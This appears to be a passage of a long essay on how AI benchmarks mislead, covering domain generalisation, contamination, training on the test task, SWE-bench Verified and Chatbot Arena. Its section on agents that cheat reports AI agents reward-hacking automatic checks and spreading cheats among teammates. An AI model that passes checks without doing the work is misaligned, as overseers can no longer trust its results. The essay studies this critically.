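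By 2020 there were dozens of such methods, and researchers had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Some didn't explain how they had chosen the settings and may have tuned them on the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common testbed, DomainBed, and compared nine methods on seven datasets under the same conditions. They repeated the study three times with fresh random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks. One of the nine methods was plain training, which pools all the training domains and minimises the average error.

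Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that plain training did better than the best published results on the four standard datasets where they compared the two. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7%, compared with a previous best of 84.5%. They credit careful tuning, a larger network, altered copies of the training pictures and, on one dataset, more training data. When all the methods had the same advantages, none beat plain training by more than a point on average. Earlier researchers therefore probably credited their new methods with some gains that better ordinary training could provide.

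One of the seven datasets, a version of MNIST with coloured digits, is an exception to the average. Colour predicts the label in the same way in two of its domains, and the relationship reverses in the third. According to *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022), standard methods do well in the first two domains and very badly in the third. The table compares accuracy (in per cent) on this dataset with the average for all seven, under three rules for choosing the settings.

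| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training, all datasets | Best other method, all datasets | Plain training, coloured digits | Best other method, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 42.6 |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

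The 70.2% score came from *invariant risk minimisation*, which looks for features whose best classifier is the same in every domain. It beat plain training by almost 12 points on the coloured digits, but only when the researchers chose its settings using the test domain. When they used held-out examples from the training domains instead, it scored 51.8% and lost its advantage. Choosing models by accuracy on data where a shortcut works favours models that use the shortcut, which is also what went wrong in the boat competition.

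Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider it invalid to choose a method's settings on a benchmark's test domain, since that domain is supposed to be unknown. A score obtained this way shows what the method could do if somebody knew how to tune it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that even without such tuning, information about the test data may leak into the usual test procedure.

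On the other six datasets, a change of domain alters how the pictures look but probably not how their features relate to the labels. A method designed to ignore unreliable features has little advantage there, so its failure to beat plain training is weak evidence that it would also fail when a shortcut stops predicting the labels.

### Shift benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

Accuracy on the line is the pattern in which models that do better on the original test also do better on shifted data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern often means the shifted data don't test whether models rely on shortcuts, so it may not show that shortcuts do little harm.

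The boat example shows how. Suppose that many models differ only in the share $b$ of pictures on which they follow the background, and that they follow the shape on the rest. Their accuracies in per cent are

$$a_{benchmark} = 90b + 85(1-b) = 85 + 5b$$

$$a_{new} = 50b + 85(1-b) = 85 - 35b$$

For every extra point on the benchmark, accuracy on the new pictures falls by 7 points, so the line slopes steeply down. Suppose a shift benchmark is built from other harbours and other cameras, but the background still fits the object in 88% of pictures. Accuracy there is $85 + 3b$, so the line slopes up and the background model scores higher again. The shortcut still works on these new pictures, so the benchmark can't show which models depend on it.

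Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift does reveal such dependence, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They also examine datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, another collection of shift benchmarks. Most show accuracy on the line, which suggests that they are unsuitable for testing whether models avoid shortcuts. They recommend using datasets without this pattern and advise against averaging results across datasets. They also suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that change the relationships in real data.

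An upward line can still be useful under their argument. If the shortcut keeps working wherever people use the model, the line's prediction is correct. But the line can't show that models have no harmful shortcuts or that methods for removing them are pointless. A missing line doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut either, because adding ordinary random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the line.

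Models with higher ordinary accuracy can also do better on a shifted test set as a whole while doing worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for groups of similar examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some made up more than half of the test set. Scattered labelling errors are unlikely to explain groups that are so large and have a common theme, although a search like this could also pick up wrongly labelled examples, because better models disagree with wrong labels more often.

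*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tested how well various shifted question-answering datasets exposed shortcuts that researchers had already documented. The datasets differed enormously in how well they did this, and some did worse than an ordinary test on data from the original source. This was partly because the original and shifted datasets contained the same shortcuts. A lower score on a new dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that the dataset tests the weakness that matters.

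### Does training on the test set make a difference?

Language models raise the same question in a different form. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a model this way on a benchmark's training set and another on its test set, and compared their accuracies on the test set. They call the relative difference the *Oracle Performance Gap*:

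$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{test} - P_{train}}{P_{test}}$$

$P_{test}$ is the accuracy of the copy trained on the test set, and $P_{train}$ is the accuracy of the copy trained on the training set. The copy trained on the test set had almost no advantage, although one would expect it to have a large one. The table gives the results for a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

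| Benchmark | No extra training | Trained on training set | Trained on test set | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler (mixed mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen problems is no longer enough to show generalisation, and that these benchmarks can't reliably distinguish further progress. The figures can also be read more favourably. Training on the training problems improved results on new problems of the same kind as much as training on the new problems themselves, as it should when a model generalises well within a distribution. The benchmarks could also still distinguish between models. On MATH, a 3-billion-parameter model trained in the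 same way scored 64.6%, more than 9 points below the larger one. On DeepScaler, even the copy trained on the test set missed more than half of the problems, so other models could still score higher.

The study contrasts these results with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. On MATH, the larger model scored 42.0% after training on worked solutions from the training set and 64.2% after training on the test set, a relative gap of 35%. But both scores are below the 68.8% it achieved with no extra training, so fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy and is a poor standard for how large a normal gap should be.

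A gap near zero shows that, for these models and this kind of training, a held-out test set hardly distinguishes a model trained on similar problems from one trained on the test itself. A shortcut that works on both the training and test sets would go unnoticed, so Chen and colleagues added three tests that change the problems.

Researchers sorted MATH problems into five difficulty levels and trained separate copies of a larger and a smaller model on each level. The larger model's copies had similar average scores across all levels, from 78.6% to 80.1%. On the hardest problems, the copy trained on the easiest level scored 52% and the copy trained on the hardest scored 64%, but the second copy had trained on those problems, which exaggerates the difference. In a further experiment with separate test problems, the scores were 50% and 52.5%. The difference was clearer for the smaller model,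 which scored 32.5% and 47.5%. Reporting scores by difficulty is useful, but the evidence that an average hides a large failure is much weaker for the larger model.

Each model trained on 2,000 very similar problems and was then tested on five sets of 80 problems, each set less like the training problems than the one before. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set, 5 on the middle set and 1.25 on the fourth, and lost 2.5 on the least similar. The smaller model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75 over the same range. The steady decline suggests that much of the benefit was specific to the training problems. The losses amount to only two or three problems out of 80, too few to establish that training did any harm.

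One paper tested two models on problems that replaced a familiar rule with an invented one, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. Only an answer that followed the new rule counted as correct. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the smaller one's from 64.2% to 36.0%. In the paper's worked examples, the models applied the familiar rule despite being told to use the new one.

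### Tests that add their own errors

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the problems with changed rules, and some of them are faulty. One defines average speed as time divided by distance and asks for the speed of a car that travels 120 km in 2 hours. The official answer is 1/60 km/h, but under the new definition the units should be hours per kilometre. If a model followed the rule carefully, its units would differ from those in the answer key.

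Chen and colleagues had three doctoral students check 50 of the problems. The students judged about 7% ambiguous and about 5% unsolvable. Even if no problem had both faults, and every fault turned a right answer into a wrong one, this would explain at most about 12 points of the larger model's 34-point drop. A sample of 50 leaves some uncertainty about the share, but faulty problems probably aren't the main cause.

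Extra difficulty is harder to rule out as a cause of the drop. A problem with an invented rule is longer and requires the solver to suppress a habit as well as do the mathematics, so people might also score lower on it. A fairer comparison would add an equally long statement of the familiar rule to the original problems and include human solvers and models without the extra training. Without such comparisons, the drop is good evidence that these models often fail to follow unfamiliar rules, but poor evidence that reinforcement learning caused the failure or that their original scores came from recitation. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are not direct evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

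### Agents that cheat

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and it can sometimes pass the automatic check without doing the work. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the security company publishes results from its own tests, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the November 2026 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate for any model was 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tests.

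Differences this large could reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent passes 85% of a benchmark's tasks but cheats in 19% of its runs, while another passes 80% and cheats in 1%. The first agent may have passed as few as 66% of the tasks without cheating, compared with at least 79% for the second.

Such a correction requires cheating rates from the benchmark itself, because agents cheat more in some settings than in others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Seeing a cheat accepted also affected later work. On a new problem with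 no teammates' work to copy, 70% of the agents that had seen one cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. The same model can therefore have very different cheating rates on two benchmarks, depending on the instructions and on what other agents have done.

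## What do scores mean when models train on the web?

A language model's benchmark score depends on its ability and on how well its training prepared it for that test. The developers of leading models choose their own training data and rarely publish it, so readers can't tell from a score alone how much each contributed. Giving every model the same extra training for the test removes much of the difference in preparation, and rankings from different benchmarks then agree better. But the adjusted score measures what a model can do after that extra training, and many people use models without it.

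### Two kinds of preparation

Designers of older benchmarks usually supplied training examples along with the test. Language model developers now gather their own training text, largely from the web, and often keep it private, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*. Benchmark designers choose only the test questions, which they often publish. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt compares this situation to an exam in which a weaker student may outscore a stronger one by cramming.

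*Contamination* means that a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. *Training on the test task* means training on material that resembles the benchmark's task but doesn't contain its test items. For a driving-theory exam, contamination would be like seeing the question paper in advance, and training on the test task would be like practising with past papers.

Contamination can happen without anyone intending it. Test sets are posted on public websites, where programs that collect training text can pick them up. Many tests also reuse public material, such as Wikipedia articles, that models train on anyway. And when evaluators send questions to a company's model over the internet, the company may store them and train later models on them. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues give the example of GPT-4. OpenAI reported that it did well on problems from the programming site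 Codeforces and said there was no contamination. In a later check, GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems it was given and none of the more recent ones. The newer problems may have been harder, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

Finding test questions in a model's training data is not enough to show that its score is inflated. According to *The Contamination Paradox*, benchmark performance increases with model size and with the number of copies of the benchmark in the training text. But the paper also cites Bordt and colleagues (2025), who found that such copies had little or no effect on models trained on very large amounts of text for their size, as leading models commonly are.

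Training on the test task is common and often deliberate. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text, but its users want it to answer questions and solve problems. Developers narrow that gap by adding worked questions and instructions to the training text, as Alibaba did for its Qwen models, or by rewriting ordinary text as questions and answers. Less directly, Google and Meta chose the mixture of training text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard such practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They don't give the model the test answers in advance, and practice at answering questions makes it more useful.

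Training on questions in a benchmark's format distorts comparisons because developers do different amounts of it. Suppose two models have learned the same facts, but only one was trained on multiple-choice questions. That model scores 65%. The other scores 45% because it often picks the wrong letter even when it has learned the answer. A reader who takes the benchmark for a test of knowledge will wrongly conclude that the higher-scoring model has learned more facts.

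### GSM1k, a fresh copy of a school-mathematics test

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By June 2024 the best models solved more than 95% of its test problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a new test, GSM1k, to find out how much of this success came from familiarity with the problems. Their approach was much like that of Recht and colleagues, who had rebuilt ImageNet's test set.

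The team at the data company Scale AI paid people to write problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one needing a given number of steps. Other workers then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team kept 1,205 of these, choosing them so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

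A lower score on GSM1k would be uninformative if the new problems were harder, so the team compared the two tests in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 problems from GSM1k.
- Two language models whose training data predate GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

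The new problems were therefore probably no harder, and may have been slightly easier, but some models' accuracy still fell by as much as 8 percentage points. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and nearly all models from the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did better on GSM1k.

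For a model with 80% accuracy, the sampling error on 1,205 problems is about 2.3 points either way, so a small drop in one model could be chance. The same drop across a family of models is much harder to attribute to chance. The drops were also modest compared with the models' accuracy. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, which it could not have memorised.

Contamination explains only part of the pattern. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it has seen before, so the team measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test problems. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but there were exceptions. Two versions of one Mistral model assigned the highest and lowest probabilities in the study but had similar drops. The Llemma models assigned very high probabilities and had almost no drop, although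 their published training data contain a few GSM8K items. Another model had one of the largest drops despite assigning fairly low probabilities. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on similar problems, or released whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K. The first would be training on the test task and the second a form of adaptivity.

The result for the leading models is good evidence that they could solve new school problems, but weak evidence that their training data were clean. Memorised answers would add little to the score of a model that can already solve 95% of such problems. The study makes a similar argument from Mistral's models. Only the largest showed no sign of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

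### Should developers report the overlap?

Only developers can search a private training set for test questions. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues argue that developers who publish a score on a public test should also release the training data or report how much of the test appears in it. They compare this to how statisticians report a confidence interval with an estimate.

"Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap" (2024) examined one leading model from each of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. It checked whether the public had enough information to judge how much of the test data had also appeared in the training data. Only nine models met this standard. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five had described how they measured or removed overlap. Three more developers provided new information after the researchers contacted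 them.

Outsiders have only limited ways to check whether a model trained on a benchmark. They can give the model the start of a test item and see whether it completes the rest word for word, or check whether it assigns the items a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. But a developer can train a model not to reveal memorised text, and these methods may also miss items that appeared only a few times in the training data. Some benchmark designers put a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can filter those files out. This doesn't help when somebody copies the questions without the string, or when the original source of the questions is also online.

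The proposal would make scores easier to interpret, but its minimum standard is low. The study did not assess how well developers measured overlap, and it notes that their methods are inconsistent and often incomplete. GPT-4 is one of the nine models that passed, even though the study uses it as its example of a misleading claim about contamination. Searching for long runs of matching words can miss paraphrases and translations. Even a perfect count of leaked items would not measure training on the test task, which by definition involves no test items.

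### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose to equalise preparation instead of trying to detect it. They fine-tune every model on the same task material before comparing scores. They liken this to the response to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became available to any athlete.

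They tested the idea on 56 *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The benchmarks were GSM8K and MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. They compared models released before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe practices that could amount to training on the test task. Newer models also tend to use more computing power in training, so the comparison has to allow for that. The study fitted the equation

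$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A model does no better than chance, $r$, until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, after which accuracy rises at a rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models trained with the same amount of computation.

The newer models' advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before retesting them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before retesting them on GSM8K. The gap shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, small enough to be due to chance. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, which would be expected if the newer ones had already been trained on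 similar material.

Another experiment changed the format of the questions. In the *completion* format, the prompt contains the question without the options, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options and the model chooses one. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in each format, in percentage points. ARC contains school science questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

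| Benchmark | Completion | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | about 7 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the multiple-choice column before practice are statistically significant. The questions and the knowledge they require are the same in both formats, so the newer models' advantage on MMLU came mostly from being better at multiple choice. Memorising MMLU's questions would not explain why the newer models did better on ARC and HellaSwag when those tests changed format.

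The adjustment changed some broader conclusions too. Qwen 1.5 had looked far better than Llama 2 and an older family, Pythia, whose models did no better than guessing. After equal practice, all three families reached similar accuracy for a given amount of computation. The adjustment also shrank progress since November 2023 about sixfold on MMLU and fivefold on GSM8K, measured by the best accuracy available at each level of computation. Even after the adjustment, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters performed about as well as Llama 2 with 70 billion, with a similar amount of training computation, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run.

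Practice also made an apparently sudden ability look gradual. Researchers call an ability *emergent* if models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and then improve quickly. On MMLU, the older models began to beat chance at about $10^{22}$ operations, but after training on 64,000 practice examples they did so at about $6 \times 10^{20}$. Much of the apparent threshold therefore came from difficulty with the test's format rather than a lack of knowledge.

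The evidence is weaker for mathematics than for MMLU. Training on 600,000 problems may teach a model mathematics as well as familiarise it with the test. If newer models had learned real mathematical skill from similar material, training older models on these problems would also close the gap. The GSM8K result shows that older models could gain the advantage with little training, but not that the advantage was only in taking tests.

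### Do the rankings agree afterwards?

If benchmarks rank models differently because the models are unequally prepared, then giving every model the same practice should also make the rankings agree. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training set, then scored the resulting 1,464 models on the test sets.

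They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$. For two benchmarks, this is the share of pairs of models that both put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Average $\tau$ across all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of pairs of models before fine-tuning and about 88% after, on average. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, $\tau$ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

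Fine-tuning might have created this agreement by making the models more alike, rather than revealing differences they already had. To check, the researchers ranked the models by how well they predicted new text from Wikipedia, the question site StackExchange and scientific papers before any fine-tuning. Among base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average $\tau$ of 0.78. The adjusted rankings therefore reflect differences that existed before fine-tuning. Agreement was only 0.51 for models already trained to follow instructions. Such training can improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

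The improvement is large, but it does not mean that a single benchmark can now separate close competitors. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the main factor behind the adjusted scores rose with the computation used in training, so much of the agreement probably consists of large models beating small ones. The choice of benchmarks may also have favoured the method, because the researchers left out six on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

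### Practice without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of a substitute matters. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on four different sets of 1,000 worked solutions. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the set. They propose a form of reinforcement learning that uses the test's own questions:

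1. The model practises on one question with a known answer and receives a reward when it is right. This teaches it the format.
2. It answers each of the other questions 32 times. The most common answer stands in for the correct one, and the model receives a reward for each response that matches it.

The second step does not give the model the correct answers to the questions it uses. The first step proved essential on a small medical model test. Without it, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases, because giving the same answer every time is perfectly consistent.

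With both steps, the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning had outscored their base model by 27 points on average, but the gap almost vanished after the procedure. Models trained on the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage. Some of the 27 points may reflect different test conditions, because the earlier scores came from the developers' own papers.

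Training on test questions would normally count as contamination, even without the answers. To check whether this mattered, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both, so the gains did not depend on having seen the particular questions. On GSM8K the procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary evaluation, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on a training set. It doesn't suit programming tasks, where two correct programs may look different and the most common answer is not a reliable sign of the correct one.

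### Potential and performance

Adjusted scores describe a model that nobody has released. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept this and say their method measures a model's potential, while direct evaluation is still the way to find out whether a model is ready for use.

Wang and Heckel's medical results show how much released and adjusted scores can differ. They gave models the full records of hospital patients and asked for a diagnosis. A small Gemma model was right 21.9% of the time as released and 42.3% after the procedure, and two Qwen models became about as accurate as doctors. A hospital planning to adapt a model to its own records would learn more from the adjusted scores, but one planning to use the small Gemma model as released would get 21.9% accuracy, whatever the reason for the low score.

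The answer to Hardt's question about the two students therefore depends on how the model will be used. Someone choosing a model to train further should prefer the abler student, while someone who needs to use a model right away may prefer the better prepared one. The owners of many commercial models don't readily let outsiders fine-tune them, so readers have only the direct score, which reflects an unknown amount of preparation.

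### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Its tasks come from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of progress in announcements of new models.

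In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. It audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

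The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. These percentages apply only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them. There were 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. If passing those 82 requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%.

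To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce exact details of some bug reports or repairs. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned an option that the bug report did not ask for but that a later version of the software included.

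The two faults make each other worse. A model that programs well gains little from memorising the fix for a well-designed task, just as the leading models gained little from memorising GSM8K. But when the tests require a name that nobody could guess, memorising the fix may be the only way to pass. Scores near the top of the scale can then rise because models have memorised more of the published fixes.

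OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software work. The audit makes this plausible but does not establish how much of any score came from memory, since a model that can recall a repair when questioned may not have relied on it during the test. Paul, in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, reports that a model scoring 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommends, and that the ranking of models did not change. If the 93.9% covers all 500 tasks, the model passed at least about 50 of the 82 faulty ones. The lower score on Pro may also reflect harder tasks. Contamination was rarer on Pro, where OpenAI found no model that could reproduce a complete repair.

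### Comparing methods and comparing models

*On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* (Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase, 2025) distinguishes between evaluating a *method*, such as a network design or a training procedure, and evaluating a *model*, the finished product. Researchers comparing methods hold everything else constant and need only the order of the results, whereas assessing what a finished model can do requires a score that is correct in itself. Most of the stable rankings of the ImageNet era compared methods, so their stability does not show that a finished model's score is correct.

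Suppose method A produces a model that would score 80% on a clean test, and method B produces one that would score 75%. If both models train on the same text, and leaked questions add 8 points to each, they score 88% and 83%. Both scores are too high, but the methods are still ranked correctly. If only the second model trains on the leaked questions, the scores are 80% and 83%, and method B wrongly appears better.

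The ImageNet evidence mostly resembles the first case. In the ImageNot experiment, for example, all the network designs were trained on the same pictures with the same tuning budget. Language model leaderboards resemble the second case, because they compare finished products whose developers chose different data. Koyejo makes a related point in *Compass and certificate*. The rebuilt ImageNet test set showed that rankings can hold up on new, harder questions, but this finding does not extend to models whose training prepared them for the task to different degrees.

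Even when methods are trained on identical data, their ranking is reliable only if any distortion affects all their scores about equally. Larger models tend to gain more from leaked questions, so a leak could favour a method that produces larger models. Rewording the questions doesn't remove unequal preparation either. Paul reports that rankings hardly changed across 264,761 paraphrased questions, but a model that leads because it was trained on multiple-choice questions would keep its lead after rewording. Giving finished models equal practice before the test brings the comparison closer to a controlled experiment, though it can't remove every difference in their training. A company that announces a record score has usually changed the data, the design and the amount of computation together, so the score doesn't show which change produced the gain.

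## What happens to scores when developers compete on them?

Developers who compete on a benchmark have a reason to raise their scores in whatever way is easiest. They can make a model more capable, but they can also test many versions and publish the luckiest, or adapt a model to the kind of answer the benchmark rewards. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes, luck alone can separate two copies of the same model by several places. Competition also makes a benchmark less useful, because the top scores eventually become too close to tell apart.

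### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The better-known version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) applies the law to language-model leaderboards. Here the regularity is that higher-scoring models tend to be more capable in general.

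The short version is too strong for benchmarks. ImageNet's ranking remained a good guide to rankings on similar pictures after almost ten years of competition. What happens to a score depends on how developers raise it. Suppose a model's score on a mathematics test goes from 80% to 84%:

- The developer may have trained ten versions and published the best result. If the versions are equally good, the extra points are luck and will disappear on new questions.
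- The developer may have taught the model the test's format. The gain will survive new questions in that format, but not a change of format.
- The model may have become better at the mathematics in the test. The gain will survive both changes, but it may not extend to other mathematics, such as writing proofs.

Publishing a lucky result makes the score overestimate how well the model would do on new questions of the same kind, and so does adaptivity (using earlier test scores to guide later choices). Learning the benchmark's format or the narrow skill it tests does not, because the model will do better on similar questions. Readers are mistaken only if they take the score as a sign of some broader ability.

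Developers can also choose which benchmark results to report. Suppose two models are equally good and their developers test both on 20 benchmarks. By luck, each model will score higher on about ten. Either developer can publish only the favourable comparisons, and every number in the announcement will be correct. Readers can't detect the selection from the announcement because the unfavourable results are missing.

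### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena started in 2023. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Because visitors keep asking new questions, no developer can memorise the test. The site turns the votes into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$. On the Arena's scale, and ignoring ties, the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

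$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\beta_j-\beta_i)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the Arena let some developers test several versions of a model under false names, publish the score of one and withdraw the rest. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories in that period.

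To measure how much luck affects scores, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

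The same margin of error corresponds to a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good models would on average score roughly 21 points, or about two standard errors, above its true level. *The Leaderboard Illusion* finds larger gains in a simulation but reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Luck of the size seen in the experiment can't produce either figure, so the simulated versions must also differ in quality.

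Choosing the highest score is less misleading if the versions differ in quality, because the winner also tends to be a better model. Suppose the true strengths of the 27 versions vary as much as the errors in measuring them. The winner will then score about 31 points above the average version, and about half of that lead will be real. Singh and colleagues treat the whole gain as a distortion. That is too harsh, since part of the gain comes from choosing a better model, but it is fair to competitors, because a company with 27 attempts can overtake one that has stronger models overall but only one attempt.

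In November 2024, members of the same research team, at the company Cohere, had already asked the operators why its model seemed to appear in fewer votes than commercial rivals. In December the operators published a policy that promised a consistent sampling rate, meaning the share of each day's votes in which a model appears. Singh and colleagues found that large differences remained in early 2025. The highest daily rate for any one model was 34% at Google and OpenAI, and 3.3% at the small company Reka. New models need more votes than established ones, which can justify a high rate on one day but does not easily explain a tenfold difference between developers.

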